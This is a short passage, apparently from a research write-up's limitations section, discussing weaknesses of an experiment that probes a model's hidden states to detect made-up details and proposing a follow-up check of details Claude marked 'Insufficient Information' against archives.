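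The passages come from the researcher, so the experiment leaves out signals that arise when a model makes up a detail itself. A model's hidden states may also represent facts from a short extra round of training differently from facts that appeared many times in its original training. A smaller study of real answers would avoid both problems. People with access to archives and paid databases could check a few hundred of the details that Claude marked "Insufficient Information" and compare the probe's scores for the true and the false ones.
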